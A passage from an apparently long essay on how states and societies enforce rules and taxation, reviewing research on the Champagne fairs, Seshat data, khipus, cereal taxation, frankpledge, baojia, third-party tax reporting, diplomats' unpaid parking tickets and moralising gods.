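Historians have objected that the fairs did not work like this. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, find no good evidence of private judges there. The counts of Champagne provided public courts, and their officials, the fair wardens, could coerce debtors. Church and town courts also heard merchants' cases. Sachs (2006), in *From St. Ives to Cyberspace*, raises a similar objection about England, where the court of the St Ives fair belonged to the abbot of Ramsey, not to the merchants.

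These objections don't change the mathematical result that a record office without force can sustain honest trade among people who value future trade enough. But merchants at the fairs could turn to courts that had both records and force, so the fairs are not an example. Modern credit bureaus are closer to the model, since lenders pay to look up a borrower and a recorded default makes later loans harder to get. Even they operate alongside courts that can order a debtor's goods seized.

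### Size and information in the Seshat database

*The role of writing and recordkeeping in the cultural evolution* (2013) lists the enforcement of norms among four ways in which writing and records help large groups cooperate. In *Memory, transaction records, and The Wealth of Nations*, Basu, Kirk and Waymire (2009) found in ethnographic data that societies which recorded transactions had more trade between strangers and a finer division of labour. They regard this as consistent with the stronger hypothesis that complex economies cannot emerge without such records. But the same association would appear if complex societies found records convenient even though they could manage without them. Knowing whether records or complexity came first would help distinguish these explanations.

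In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) looked for an order of events in Seshat, a database that codes the features of past societies century by century. Their sample covers 285 polities, from villages to empires, in 30 regions. It begins in the Neolithic and ends before industrialisation. Some polities appear in several centuries, so there are 414 data points.

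An earlier team had condensed 51 variables into nine scores. Four describe scale: population, territory, the population of the capital, and the number of levels in the hierarchy. The other five describe government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of texts, and money. The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between cases. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation.

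The first component accounts for 77.2% of the variance. All nine scores load positively on it (0.80 to 0.93), so it works as an overall measure of size and complexity. The second accounts for only 6.0%. Writing (0.31), money (0.28) and texts (0.24) raise it, while territory (−0.35), the capital's population (−0.27) and total population (−0.25) lower it. A polity scores high on this component, which might be called its information balance, if it has more writing and money than its size would suggest.

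The earlier team had discussed only the overall measure. Shin and colleagues objected that a small component can still contain a regular pattern. If someone plots points along a sine wave, the first component can account for 98% of the variance without showing the wave.

They found such a wave in Seshat. As the overall measure rises, the average information balance first falls, then rises, then falls again. Polities at first grow mainly in size. At an overall score of about −2.5, which the researchers call the Scale Threshold, writing, money and texts begin to develop faster than size. At about −0.5, the Information Threshold, size again grows faster. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, describes an information bottleneck in Washington State University's *Information tech played key role in ancient civilization growth*: "Without innovations like writing or a system of currency, further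 expansion became very rare."

Japan's Kansai region illustrates the later part of the sequence. Its overall score was −0.57 around AD 400 and 0.20 a century later, when the elite was moving towards registering commoners and controlling them directly. By 600 the score had reached 1.64, and the region had a national treasury, along with a script and fiscal policies taken from China. The dominant clan's territory grew considerably over the same two centuries.

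The Americas fit the pattern badly. Information balance rises between the thresholds in nearly all Old World regions, but most of the American polities in the sample never reach the Scale Threshold. Cahokia, near modern St Louis, just misses it, with a score of −2.57 in 1200. Shin and colleagues infer that these societies were under less pressure to develop writing because they did not grow large enough, perhaps for lack of animals that could carry people or heavy loads. However, the sample includes only six American regions and leaves out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs.

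Other patterns in the data may be artefacts. The polities form two clusters on the overall measure, but Shin and colleagues think this is probably because the data for different regions begin at different dates and levels of complexity, rather than because there are two stable kinds of society. Large polities also come to resemble one another, perhaps only because they have reached the maximum on variables chosen for pre-modern societies. The researchers describe the thresholds as porous and located them mainly by inspecting graphs.

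Despite its name, the "Information Threshold" is a point on the overall measure, so a polity can cross it through size alone, as the Inka did. In 1500 the region around Cuzco, their capital, had an overall score of 0.02 and an extremely low information balance of −2.26. The thresholds therefore describe the average path, and polities can depart from it. None of the nine scores measures how well a society enforced its rules. Seshat is decent evidence that large polities tended to acquire writing and money before they grew much larger, but only indirect evidence about why.

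### Taxes, temples and the first scribes

Writing could have made taxation possible, or rulers who already taxed people could have adopted writing to keep tax records. Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*, compared these two possibilities using data from 868 cultures. They placed the cultures on a family tree of languages, which lets a statistical model estimate how often a trait appeared or disappeared along the branches. If writing appears more often on branches that already have taxation than on branches that don't, taxation probably came first.

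That is roughly what they found. Writing was more likely to emerge in societies that raised taxes, which fits the proposal that people adopted writing to record taxes. Opie and Atkinson warn that a causal reading depends on their model's assumptions, and that small samples for some traits make several results less reliable. The preprint *Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses* goes further and argues that the method cannot identify what caused states to form.

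The study's results on writing call for caution because a tree of languages tracks what cultures inherit from their ancestors much better than what they borrow from neighbours. Japan, for example, adopted its script from China, although Japanese and Chinese are not related languages. If many societies acquired writing this way, the tree may put the origins of writing in the wrong places. The study still makes it less plausible that writing had to come before taxation, but the first tax collectors may have kept records of some other kind.

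Mesopotamia offers direct evidence of other kinds of records, because people there kept accounts long before they could write. They used clay tokens to stand for goods, then sealed the tokens inside clay balls, and later pressed numbers into flat tablets. Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan call these numerical tablets proto-writing in *Writing and the State*. With true writing, which appeared at Uruk in about 3300 BCE, people could also list people and resources and combine many transactions in one document.

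Benati and colleagues collected data on 32 polities in Mesopotamia and western Iran at 50-year intervals from 3500 to 2900 BCE. They compared each polity before and after it adopted true writing, allowing for changes that affected all polities at once. Polities that adopted writing had more and larger government buildings and more signs of a bureaucracy with several levels. The results were much the same when the researchers compared writing in one 50-year period with outcomes in the next.

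They found no such effect on coercive capacity, which they measured by fortifications and metal weapons. These were associated with proto-writing instead. On this evidence, writing helped rulers administer people and goods but did not add to the means of coercion that rulers had already developed.

The measures are indirect because no list of officials survives for most of these sites. The researchers inferred layers of bureaucracy from images on seals and statues, such as scenes of supervised work or a bearded "priest-king". Rule by a religious elite predicts well whether a site adopted writing, while the site's size and distance from Uruk do not. When Benati and colleagues account for religious rule, the only apparent effect of writing that remains is the one on administrative scenes on seals.

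They suggest that temple elites adopted writing, which then strengthened the state. But temples may have put up large buildings and appointed officials for reasons unrelated to writing, and also happened to employ scribes. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

According to Benati and colleagues, the southern temples took an interest in writing because they organised large numbers of unrelated people and needed formal procedures to hold them to what they owed. Rulers in the north relied instead on kin, who had personal obligations to one another. Early scribes at Uruk counted labourers by sex and age, using the same methods as for livestock, and calculated future debts. The northern cities also controlled stored goods, but with seals and tokens, and they managed for centuries without true writing.

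### Large states without writing

Benati and colleagues consider it settled that states can exist without writing. States emerged before writing did, and some large ones, such as the Inka and the Asante, never developed it. The Inka ruled perhaps ten million people along the Andes when the Spanish arrived in the 1530s. They kept accounts on sets of knotted cords called khipus (or quipus).

A khipu has a main cord with other cords hanging from it, sometimes hundreds. In 1912 Leland Locke, an American historian of mathematics, showed that the knots on many khipus represent decimal numbers. A knot's height on the cord gives its place value, with units at the bottom, then tens, then hundreds. A cord for 352 has three single knots near the top, five single knots further down, and a long knot with two turns at the bottom. An empty space stands for zero. Because units have their own kinds of knot,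 a reader can see where a number ends. Some cords give the total of a group of others, so a reader can check the sums.

Khipus let officials pass information to people who had not seen what it described. *Khipu Accounting in Ancient Peru* (Urton and Brezine, 2005) examines a set of related khipus from Puruchuco, an Inka site near Lima. Numbers on some add up to numbers on others, as if local accountants had passed totals to their superiors, or superiors had divided quotas among local groups. After the conquest, the lords of Xauxa used khipus to give a Spanish court in Lima a detailed account of what they had supplied to the Spaniards since the 1530s. The judges could not read the cords, so keepers read them aloud, reporting goods handed over decades before.

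It is less clear how much khipus recorded about individuals. Medrano and Urton (2018) compared six khipus from the Santa Valley in Peru with a Spanish census of 1670 that lists 132 tribute payers. The khipus contain 133 groups of six cords, and Medrano and Urton propose that each group stands for one payer. If they are right, a khipu could show who had paid and who hadn't, although these examples date from more than a century after the conquest. Many other khipus don't follow Locke's rules, and nobody can yet read them. Researchers also disagree about how much a keeper had to remember to interpret the cords.

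The Asante kingdom, which dominated most of what is now Ghana in the early nineteenth century, is a less clear case. It had no script of its own, and spokesmen at the king's court conducted much of its business orally. But the historian Ivor Wilks documented Muslim scholars in Kumasi, the capital, who wrote in Arabic for the king, and the anthropologist R. S. Rattray reported that treasury officials used cowrie shells to track gold dust taken from a chest.

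The Inka therefore show that a large state can do without writing, but they leave open whether it needs records. A counterexample would be a state that collected taxes or labour for generations while relying only on ordinary memory for who owed what, and neither the Inka nor the Asante did that. A record need not be a physical object. Someone whose job is to memorise debts and judgments and recite them when asked also keeps a record that others can consult, although it is lost if that person dies without a successor.

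The Turkana can enforce their norm against cowardice without records because age-mates deal with a case while the witnesses are still there to describe it. Inka officials needed records to enforce an obligation to work for the state for a set number of days, because the obligation recurred every year and an official might never have met the people who owed the work. They kept these records on knotted cords called khipu, which could be made only after someone had counted the households.

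## How states learned what people owed and did

An Inka official could check fairly easily whether a household had sent a man to work. A harvest tax takes more information, because the official has to know how much each farmer grew, and farmers have a reason to understate it. The political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" to mean how easily a ruler can observe and measure people, goods and activities. Researchers know more about legibility in taxation than in any other area, because an audit can reveal the difference between what someone owed and what they declared.

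### Crops that a tax collector can find

Wheat, barley, rice and maize ripen above ground, and a whole field ripens at about the same time. Scott argued in *Against the Grain* that this made them the natural tax base for early states. An assessor could grade the fields by soil, multiply their area by the usual yield, and cut a sample just before the harvest if the year looked unusual. Or a collector could wait until the farmers had threshed and stored the grain, then take a share.

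Cassava is much harder to tax. Farmers can leave the roots in the ground and dig them up at any time of year. The roots are about 70% water and rot soon after harvest, so a collector who seized some would have to get a heavy load to the capital quickly.

In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) use this contrast to build a theory of why states arose in some farming regions and not others. They argue that a ruler doesn't need a surplus to begin with, because taxation creates one. Suppose each family grows just enough grain to live on, and a collector takes part of it. The population shrinks, the remaining farmers have more land each and produce more per head, and the collector takes the difference. The usual explanation, which goes back to Adam Smith, is that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus fed rulers and soldiers. Mayshar and colleagues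 object that when there is more food, the population normally grows and eats it.

Farmers can respond by growing something else. Mayshar and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where women, especially single women, prefer bitter and toxic varieties of cassava, although these take much more work to make edible. Thieves prefer the sweet kind. One woman described neighbours who lost a whole field of it overnight.

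### Testing the cereal theory

The first test uses the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies. Its five-step scale of political hierarchy runs from no authority above the local community to a large state. Societies that lived mainly on cereals score about 0.7 steps higher than others. But rulers may have made their subjects grow cereals, in which case the hierarchy came first.

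Mayshar and colleagues therefore needed something that affected the choice of crop without depending on politics. They used climate data to calculate how many calories per hectare the land could yield under cereals, and subtracted what it could yield under roots and tubers. A one-standard-deviation increase in this cereal advantage raises a society's probability of relying on cereals by about 0.2. In the 2019 version of the paper, it also raises hierarchy by 0.24 steps. If the climate affects hierarchy only through the choice of crop, dividing 0.24 by 0.2 gives the effect of growing cereals, which is about 1.2 steps, or roughly the distance from a large chiefdom to a state.

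After accounting for the cereal advantage, the researchers found no sign that generally productive land leads to more hierarchy. But the two effects are hard to separate because land that suits cereals also tends to be productive, with a correlation of almost 0.8 between the two measures. In one specification of the 2019 version, the effect of cereals was no longer statistically significant after the researchers added land productivity, but it was significant again when they compared societies within the same continent.

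A second test uses the exchange of crops after Columbus. Before 1500, maize was the only major cereal in the Americas, and the Old World had yams but no potatoes, sweet potatoes or cassava. The exchange changed the cereal advantage by a different amount in almost every region. Across the territories of 151 modern countries between 1000 and 1950, an increase of one standard deviation in the cereal advantage raised hierarchy by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Land productivity again had no detectable effect.

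However, most of the change in hierarchy came in the sixteenth century, and by the paper's own account farmers in Europe and Africa didn't take up American crops until the seventeenth. European conquest was also changing governments at the time. The estimate shrinks by about a third when the researchers leave out colonies and protectorates, and the result still holds when they drop all the years from 1500 to 1750.

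Archaeological evidence supports the same conclusion. The researchers divided the world into one-degree squares and identified those where wild relatives of cereals grew but wild relatives of roots and tubers did not. About 21% of those squares contained a city by AD 400, compared with 1.3% of the rest.

None of this directly tests whether cereals mattered because officials could tax them. The best evidence on that question covers only 56 societies, whose tax burden ethnographers had rated from 0 to 2. Growing cereals raised the rating by about 1, but the link between climate and taxation was no longer statistically significant in comparisons within continents. Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations. For example, villagers may have needed leaders to run a shared granary, or grain may have encouraged trade, which required someone to keep order.

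Individual cases provide limited evidence. When the sweet potato reached New Guinea in the seventeenth century, output and population rose substantially, but the highlands remained politically fragmented. In the Congo, the Bushong adopted maize and became subjects of a kingdom, while their neighbours the Lele avoided cereals and resisted rule by others. The Bushong case is ambiguous because their leader promoted maize, so political power may have come before the crop.

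Opie and Atkinson, whose family tree of cultures suggested that writing followed taxation, also found that grain growing most likely came before states and predicted later taxation. Intensive farming was as likely to result from state formation as to cause it. Their article *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago* adds that, as states formed, societies tended to lose crops that were hard to tax. The same doubts about their method apply to these findings.

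Even grain could be hard to tax. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022) argues that where neighbouring fields had different crop cycles, collecting taxes often took more effort than an early state could manage.

### Warfare, and land with nowhere else to go

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) reached a different conclusion using the Seshat database. It tested 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. The best model combined rising agricultural productivity with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE.

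This need not contradict Mayshar and colleagues, who found no effect of productivity, because the two studies measure different things. Mayshar and colleagues used what the land could yield in a given climate, since actual yields may depend on the state, for instance if it builds canals. Turchin and colleagues studied how societies grew more complex over thousands of years. Iron weapons and cavalry may explain why empires expanded, but they came too late to explain the first states, which arose about 2,000 years earlier.

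David Schönholzer and Pieter François emphasise how hard it was for people to leave. They measure this by taking the agricultural productivity of a place before there were states and subtracting the average for its surroundings. The Nile valley scores high because it was fertile land surrounded by desert. According to *The Origins of States*, a summary of their work, states were much more likely to form in such places. Even before states appeared, 76% of societies there had public goods such as irrigation works, roads or food stores, compared with 20% elsewhere.

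The summary suggests that the cereal theory may therefore rest on a spurious correlation, because people in these places both built food stores and formed states. The food stores alone don't show this, since a society has no use for a large store until it has a crop that keeps. A better test would compare cereal and root farmers on land that was equally hard to leave. *Early State Formation* rejects the whole idea that people were trapped and argues that early states arose where wild food was unusually abundant.

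Mayoral and Olsson (2024), in *Floods, droughts, and environmental circumscription in early state development*, argue that Egypt's ruling elite could tax farmers heavily when the land outside the valley was poor, because the farmers had few other places to live. An earlier version, *Pharaoh's Cage* (2019), found that more rain outside the valley led immediately to more pyramid building and military activity, and later to more political instability. Mayoral and Olsson attribute the instability to farmers who now had somewhere else to live. This means that a tax collector who can see the whole harvest still has little power over a farmer who can leave.

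These theories answer partly different questions. Weapons help explain how a ruler could force people to pay, and the difficulty of leaving helps explain why people stayed. Cereals help explain how a collector knew what to take. Researchers have not settled which of these conditions was usually missing where states failed to form. Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, concludes that the field needs more tests of mechanisms. He also finds that early states were very diverse, and that some had no bureaucrats and nobody clearly in charge. In his sample of past political communities, size and political complexity are uncorrelated. This gives reason to doubt that larger populations always acquired more government, though his measure of complexity doesn't include how much monitoring took place.

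### Making neighbours answerable

Later rulers found other things that officials could count without the taxpayer's help. England abolished its unpopular hearth tax in 1689, partly because collectors had to enter homes to count the hearths. From 1696 it taxed windows, which a collector could count from the street. Proposals to govern AI by tracking chips follow similar reasoning. But windows were only a rough guide to wealth, and people could brick them up. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in *The Window Tax* (2015), found that eighteenth-century houses clustered at 9, 14 and 19 windows, just below the numbers at which the tax rose.

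A theft at night leaves nothing for an official to count, and medieval England had no police force. But a thief's neighbours often knew where he was and what company he kept. Under a system called frankpledge, most men and boys over 12 had to belong to a tithing, which was a group of about ten or, in some places, all the men of a village. The system covered most of the country, though it was absent from much of the north and the Welsh border. If a member of a tithing committed a crime, the others had to produce him in court, and they paid a fine if he escaped.

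The sheriff, or a lord who had acquired the right, regularly checked that everyone who should be in a tithing was in one. So the Crown needed a list of groups and had to notice when a suspect failed to appear. It left watching and catching him to his neighbours, who were far better placed to do it.

The groups had to be small. If the fine for losing a suspect were 90 pence, each of the nine remaining men in a tithing of ten would pay 10 pence, enough to be worth some trouble to avoid. In a town of 10,000, each person's share would be less than a hundredth of a penny, too little to motivate anyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky's result against collective punishment concerns large groups, so it doesn't rule out a scheme that divides a country into thousands of small ones.

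Frankpledge could still punish nine people who had done nothing wrong. Daryl Levinson defends the logic of such arrangements in *Collective Sanctions* (2003), arguing that groups can often identify and control wrongdoers more easily than outsiders can. But this requires the group to have enough control over its members. A tithing faced the same penalty whether a man slipped away while the others slept or escaped with their help. Group liability also made strangers a risk. The Assize of Clarendon, a royal law of 1166, barred people outside the boroughs from lodging unknown travellers, and normally allowed the boroughs to lodge them for only one night.

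Chinese governments used a similar method on a much larger scale. In 1070 the Song dynasty minister Wang Anshi grouped households in tens under a system called baojia. Members had to report serious crimes like murder and robbery, and the state could punish those who knew of a crime and kept quiet. Under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), the usual plan put ten households in a pai, ten pai in a jia and ten jia in a bao, each with its own head. Every household was supposed to display a placard listing its members. By 1800 a county magistrate might govern more than 200,000 people. At five people per household, 200,000 people would form 40 bao, and the magistrate needed to deal directly only with the head of each.

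Punishing people for failing to report a crime, rather than for the crime itself, has the advantage that they gain nothing by covering it up together. But it works only if the state sometimes learns of crimes they did not report, and magistrates often had no other source. Kung-chuan Hsiao concluded in *Rural China* (1960) that the baojia seldom worked as intended in the nineteenth century. Many heads were people of low standing who could not safely offend powerful neighbours, and they had good reason to certify that all was well.

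Japan's colonial government in Taiwan began using the baojia in 1898 and, from its own point of view, got much better results. Ching-chih Chen's history of the Taiwanese system (1975) credits much of this to the police, who supervised the baojia heads closely. The two cases differ in many other ways, but they suggest that group liability reduces how much monitoring a state must do, and that the state still has to check what neighbours tell it.

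### A second record of the same income

Income tax offices face the same difficulty when taxpayers report on themselves. Suppose a taxpayer can save an amount t by hiding some income. If caught, they must pay t plus a penalty of θ times t. In terms of the deterrence condition, g is t and S is (1 + θ) × t, so a self-interested taxpayer declares the income when

p × (1 + θ) ≥ 1.

If the penalty equals the tax evaded, the chance of being caught, p, must be at least one half to deter cheating. Tax offices audit far fewer than half of taxpayers, so under this condition, cheating should be widespread. Yet most people in rich countries pay most of their income tax.

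In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax authority to investigate why. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters to some of the employees in both halves, warning either that it would certainly audit them or that it would audit half of those who received the letter.

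Employers, banks and public agencies had already reported some income directly to the tax authority, which is called third-party reporting. For the rest, such as much income from self-employment, the authority relied on what taxpayers declared. The auditors found that people had failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and around 40% of the rest. Because third parties reported about 95% of all income, overall evasion was only about 2%.

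The explanation is that p differs between the two kinds of income. A computer can compare every tax return with the employer's report, so someone who leaves out a salary is almost certain to be caught. Kleven and colleagues let the probability of detection depend on the amount hidden, h. A self-interested taxpayer keeps hiding income until

[p(h) + p′(h) × h] × (1 + θ) = 1.

The second term in the bracket appears because hiding a little more income may draw attention to everything already hidden. The probability of detection stays low while the taxpayer hides only self-reported income, then jumps towards 1 when they start to hide income that someone else has reported, so they stop at about that point.

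The effects of the letters and the earlier audits fit this explanation. Both led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was almost nothing left to correct. The experiment did not randomly assign who reported the income, and wages differ from business earnings in other ways. Auditors also probably missed some cash income, so true evasion may have been higher. But an unusual Danish willingness to pay tax is unlikely to explain the difference, since Danes hid a large share of the income that no third party reported.

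Employers can deduct wages from their taxable profit, so they have a reason to report them even though employees would gain by hiding them. But where other taxes on wages are high, both may gain by hiding the wages and sharing the tax they save. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016) argue in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* that this kind of agreement breaks down in large companies, which need accurate accounts to run their business. Any employee with access to those accounts could reveal the fraud, so a larger group, unusually, makes a breach easier to detect. If each employee has a 1% chance of revealing it in a year, the chance of exposure is about 5% in a company with five employees and above 99% in one with 500.

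### Paper trails between firms

Value added tax (VAT) gives companies a similar reason to report on one another. A firm charges VAT on its sales and deducts the VAT it has paid on its purchases. At Chile's rate of 19%, a baker who buys flour for 100 and sells bread for 250 owes 47.5 on the bread minus the 19 paid on the flour, or 28.5. The baker can't deduct the 19 without an invoice, and so wants the flour sale recorded even if the miller doesn't. The person who buys the bread can't deduct anything and has no such reason to ask for a receipt.

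Dina Pomeranz tested whether these invoices deter evasion in *No Taxation without Information* (2015), with two randomised experiments covering more than 400,000 Chilean firms. In the first, the tax authority sent about 100,000 of them a letter announcing closer monitoring. The firms then declared more tax, but the letter had less effect on reported sales to other firms than on reported sales to consumers. The threat of an audit would have less effect on sales between firms if invoices already led firms to report them accurately.

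The second experiment measured how the threat of an audit affected a firm's suppliers and customers. The authority selected about 5,600 small firms that it suspected of evasion and told a random half of them that an audit was coming. The warned firms' suppliers began to pay more VAT, but their customers did not. A firm that expects an audit wants invoices for everything it has bought, and each invoice is evidence of a supplier's sale. The authority therefore also obtained information about firms it hadn't contacted.

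In both countries, the authority relied on records that people already had reasons to keep, without watching anyone work or trade. This method can't check a claim when no second record exists. In *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied firms in Ecuador that had declared less revenue than other records suggested. When the tax authority pointed out the discrepancy, the firms that amended their returns declared more revenue. But they also raised their declared costs, which were harder to check, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so the state collected very little more.

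The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to create the record missing at the end of the VAT chain, where shops sell to consumers. It gave consumers tax rebates and lottery tickets if they asked for receipts, and let them check online whether the shop had reported the sale. Joana Naritomi found in *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019) that this raised firms' reported sales by at least 21% over four years. Firms also claimed higher expenses, but the state still collected 9.3% more tax after paying the rewards.

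## Compliance when nobody is watching

Danish taxpayers declared around 60% of the income that no employer or bank had reported for them, although the tax authority would probably not have noticed if many of them had declared less. The deterrence condition leaves out whatever made them honest, but it is easy to add. Let m be what breaking a rule costs a person in guilt, fear of a god or loss of self-respect, in the same units as the gain g. The person keeps the rule when

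p × S + m ≥ g.

For the trader who could gain 100 by selling short weight and faced a penalty of 400, an m of 60 lowers the chance of a sanction needed to deter cheating from 25% to 10%. If m is 100 or more, the trader needs no monitoring. Scholars who think monitoring matters less than it seems point to norms people have internalized, gods people expect to punish them, governments people feel they ought to obey, and laws from which people learn what their neighbours will punish.

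Some large populations have lived without any hierarchy that could have monitored them. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* (Hamilton, Walker and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,121 traditional societies, each made up of people who share a language and culture. Of these, 412 recognised no political authority above the local community. They typically had about 5,000 people, but the spread of the figures implies that roughly one in six had more than 100,000. Two villages can share a language without trading, lending or enforcing any rule together, so the population counts alone don't show that 100,000 people kept costly norms towards one another.

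### Diplomats and parking tickets

For years, New York City could ticket United Nations diplomats for illegal parking but could not make them pay, because they had diplomatic immunity. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used these tickets to compare officials from 149 countries who worked in the same part of Manhattan and faced the same lack of penalties. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, totaling over $18 million in fines.

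When S is zero, a self-interested driver parks illegally whenever it is convenient. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year and Egypt's 141, but those from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had almost none. Diplomats from countries that experts and investors rated as more corrupt tended to have more unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel estimate that moving from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's would cut unpaid tickets by about 80%. The pattern held after they adjusted for income per head. It also held among tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN, when few diplomats could have been parking for work.

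Corruption at home was still a poor predictor of how any particular country's diplomats behaved, with a raw correlation of only 0.18 with tickets per diplomat. Kuwait had the most tickets despite a fairly good corruption score, while diplomats from Colombia and Ecuador, which had poor scores, left none unpaid. Some diplomats may also have complied more from fear of their own governments than from conscience. But Fisman and Miguel found little press coverage that could have embarrassed anyone and no sign that early offenders went home sooner, and a former city official told them that missions rarely if ever punished staff over tickets. They admit that this evidence is not conclusive.

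In October 2002 the State Department let the city take away the diplomatic plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets, and unpaid tickets fell by about 98%. In the data on individual diplomats, the average fell from 0.90 unpaid tickets a month to 0.02. Kuwait's average fell from 249 a year to 0.15. Fisman and Miguel estimate that tickets fell by about 97% even when paid ones are included, so diplomats were not simply paying their fines and parking as before. Diplomats from more corrupt countries still had proportionately more tickets than others, but the numbers were so low that the difference hardly mattered.

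The years of immunity are good evidence that some people keep a rule when nobody can punish them, but weaker evidence about what happens when nobody is watching, because traffic officers wrote tickets throughout and the city stored them. In 2002 the city gained a sanction (S) without any change in the chance of detection (p). It could use the sanction at once because it already knew whose cars had unpaid tickets.

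The norms also seem to have weakened over time. Diplomats collected more tickets the longer they stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was steepest among those from the least corrupt countries, who started from a very low level. Almost all of the increase came before the crackdown. It is less certain that the increase differed between countries, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis compared each diplomat only with their own record over time.

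A local church tax in Bavaria offers a similar test. The Protestant church levies it on members, and historically took no action against those who underpaid. Dwenger, Kleven, Rasul and Rincke reported in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (2016) that about a fifth of members still paid at least what they owed. That is a large share for a tax without penalties, but too small to fund a state. When the researchers introduced a threat of enforcement, they found no sign that it weakened members' existing willingness to pay, although the experiment with notes in fixed pairs had given some reason to fear it would.

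### Gods who punish

A believer who expects a god to see and punish every theft thinks punishment is almost certain, even when no other person is watching. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan argued in *Big Gods* (2013) that this helps explain how strangers came to cooperate in large societies. In his account, members of groups that believed in powerful gods who cared about morality could trust one another more easily, so these groups grew and won converts at the expense of others. In a 2016 version of the argument, Norenzayan and colleagues treated such beliefs as one of several factors that helped already complex societies consolidate and grow.

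The best evidence that these beliefs affect behaviour comes from a game in which nobody can detect cheating. A player has 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. Before each roll, the player silently chooses a cup. One colour means the coin should go into the chosen cup, and the other means it should go into the remaining cup. Only the player knows which cup they chose, so a dishonest player can favour either one. If everyone plays honestly, each cup gets an average of about 15 coins over many players.

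Purzycki and colleagues (2016) ran this game with 591 people in eight communities, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to Hindus in Mauritius. The coins in one cup went to a distant stranger of the same religion, and those in the other to the player or to a local believer. People who rated their moralistic god as more punishing and more aware of human thoughts and actions put more coins in the stranger's cup. Lang and colleagues (2019) extended this research to 2,228 people in 15 societies. Belief in a watchful, punishing god was again associated with less favouritism towards local people, and with more sharing with distant believers in a second game where players simply divided money. Results for people of other religions varied from place to place.

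These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so people who are careful about following rules may also be more likely to believe that gods punish. The stakes were also small. But the game avoids the main weakness of most research on honesty, because the experimenters could not tell whether any one player had cheated.

Whitehouse, François and colleagues used the Seshat database to investigate whether such gods helped to create large societies. In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019), they reported that moralising gods usually appeared after the steepest growth in complexity, in societies of more than about a million people. They thought the gods might still have helped to sustain empires with many ethnic groups.

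Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that the database had no information on moralising gods either way for 490 of the 801 observations in the statistical tests, or 61%. The analysis had entered all of these as societies without such gods, and the original article didn't mention it. Most were small societies without writing, whose beliefs nobody had recorded. In Hawaii, for example, moralising gods first appear in the data when Europeans arrived and wrote about them. Only one of the 12 regions, the middle Yellow River valley in China, had any firm evidence that such gods were absent before they first appeared in the data.

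When Beheim and colleagues left out the missing observations, moralising gods became likely in much smaller societies. Moving the gods' first appearance back by just one century in each region reversed the order of events. *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, an early reply from one of the original authors, objected that the critics had mishandled places where an already complex society brought its gods by conquest or diffusion. The published critique therefore also included an analysis without six regions where conquerors or missionaries had brought the gods. In the six that remained, complexity grew at about the same rate before and after the gods appeared, and the critics had to move the dates back by 300 years to reverse the original result.

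The original team retracted the article in July 2021 after its own reanalysis weakened the conclusions, according to Retraction Watch (2021). In June 2022, Whitehouse, François and colleagues published a corrected version with more data, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, and maintained that the main finding stood. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Big Gods and big science* that warfare and productive farming had encouraged both complexity and moralising religion, and that neither complexity nor religion had caused the other.

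Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, faulted every stage of the new work, from producing the data to reporting the results, and called the question unresolved. Turchin and colleagues answered that the critics had overlooked more than 400 pages of notes justifying the data, and had tested the method on a simulation with unrealistic assumptions. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, and Norenzayan co-wrote the 2021 critique.

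Watts and colleagues (2015) ran a separate test using the family tree of Austronesian languages, which range from Madagascar to Easter Island. Belief in supernatural punishment for a broad range of wrongs tended to come before political complexity, but belief in a supreme moralising god did not. This fits a weaker form of Norenzayan's hypothesis. However, a language tree is poor at tracking beliefs that societies borrowed from each other.

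The order of events matters less to the question of monitoring than this dispute suggests. Even if moralising gods came first, societies that believed in them might have needed just as many officials. To show that belief reduces the need for monitoring, researchers would have to compare the amount of monitoring in similar societies with and without that belief. Seshat's dates for the first moralising gods can't provide that comparison.

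### Obeying because the authority is fair, and because others pay

People may also obey an authority because they consider it legitimate, meaning entitled to their obedience. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding and littering, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who felt a duty to obey the law reported breaking it less often, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to get caught. Respondents were more likely to feel this duty if they believed the police and courts treated people fairly.

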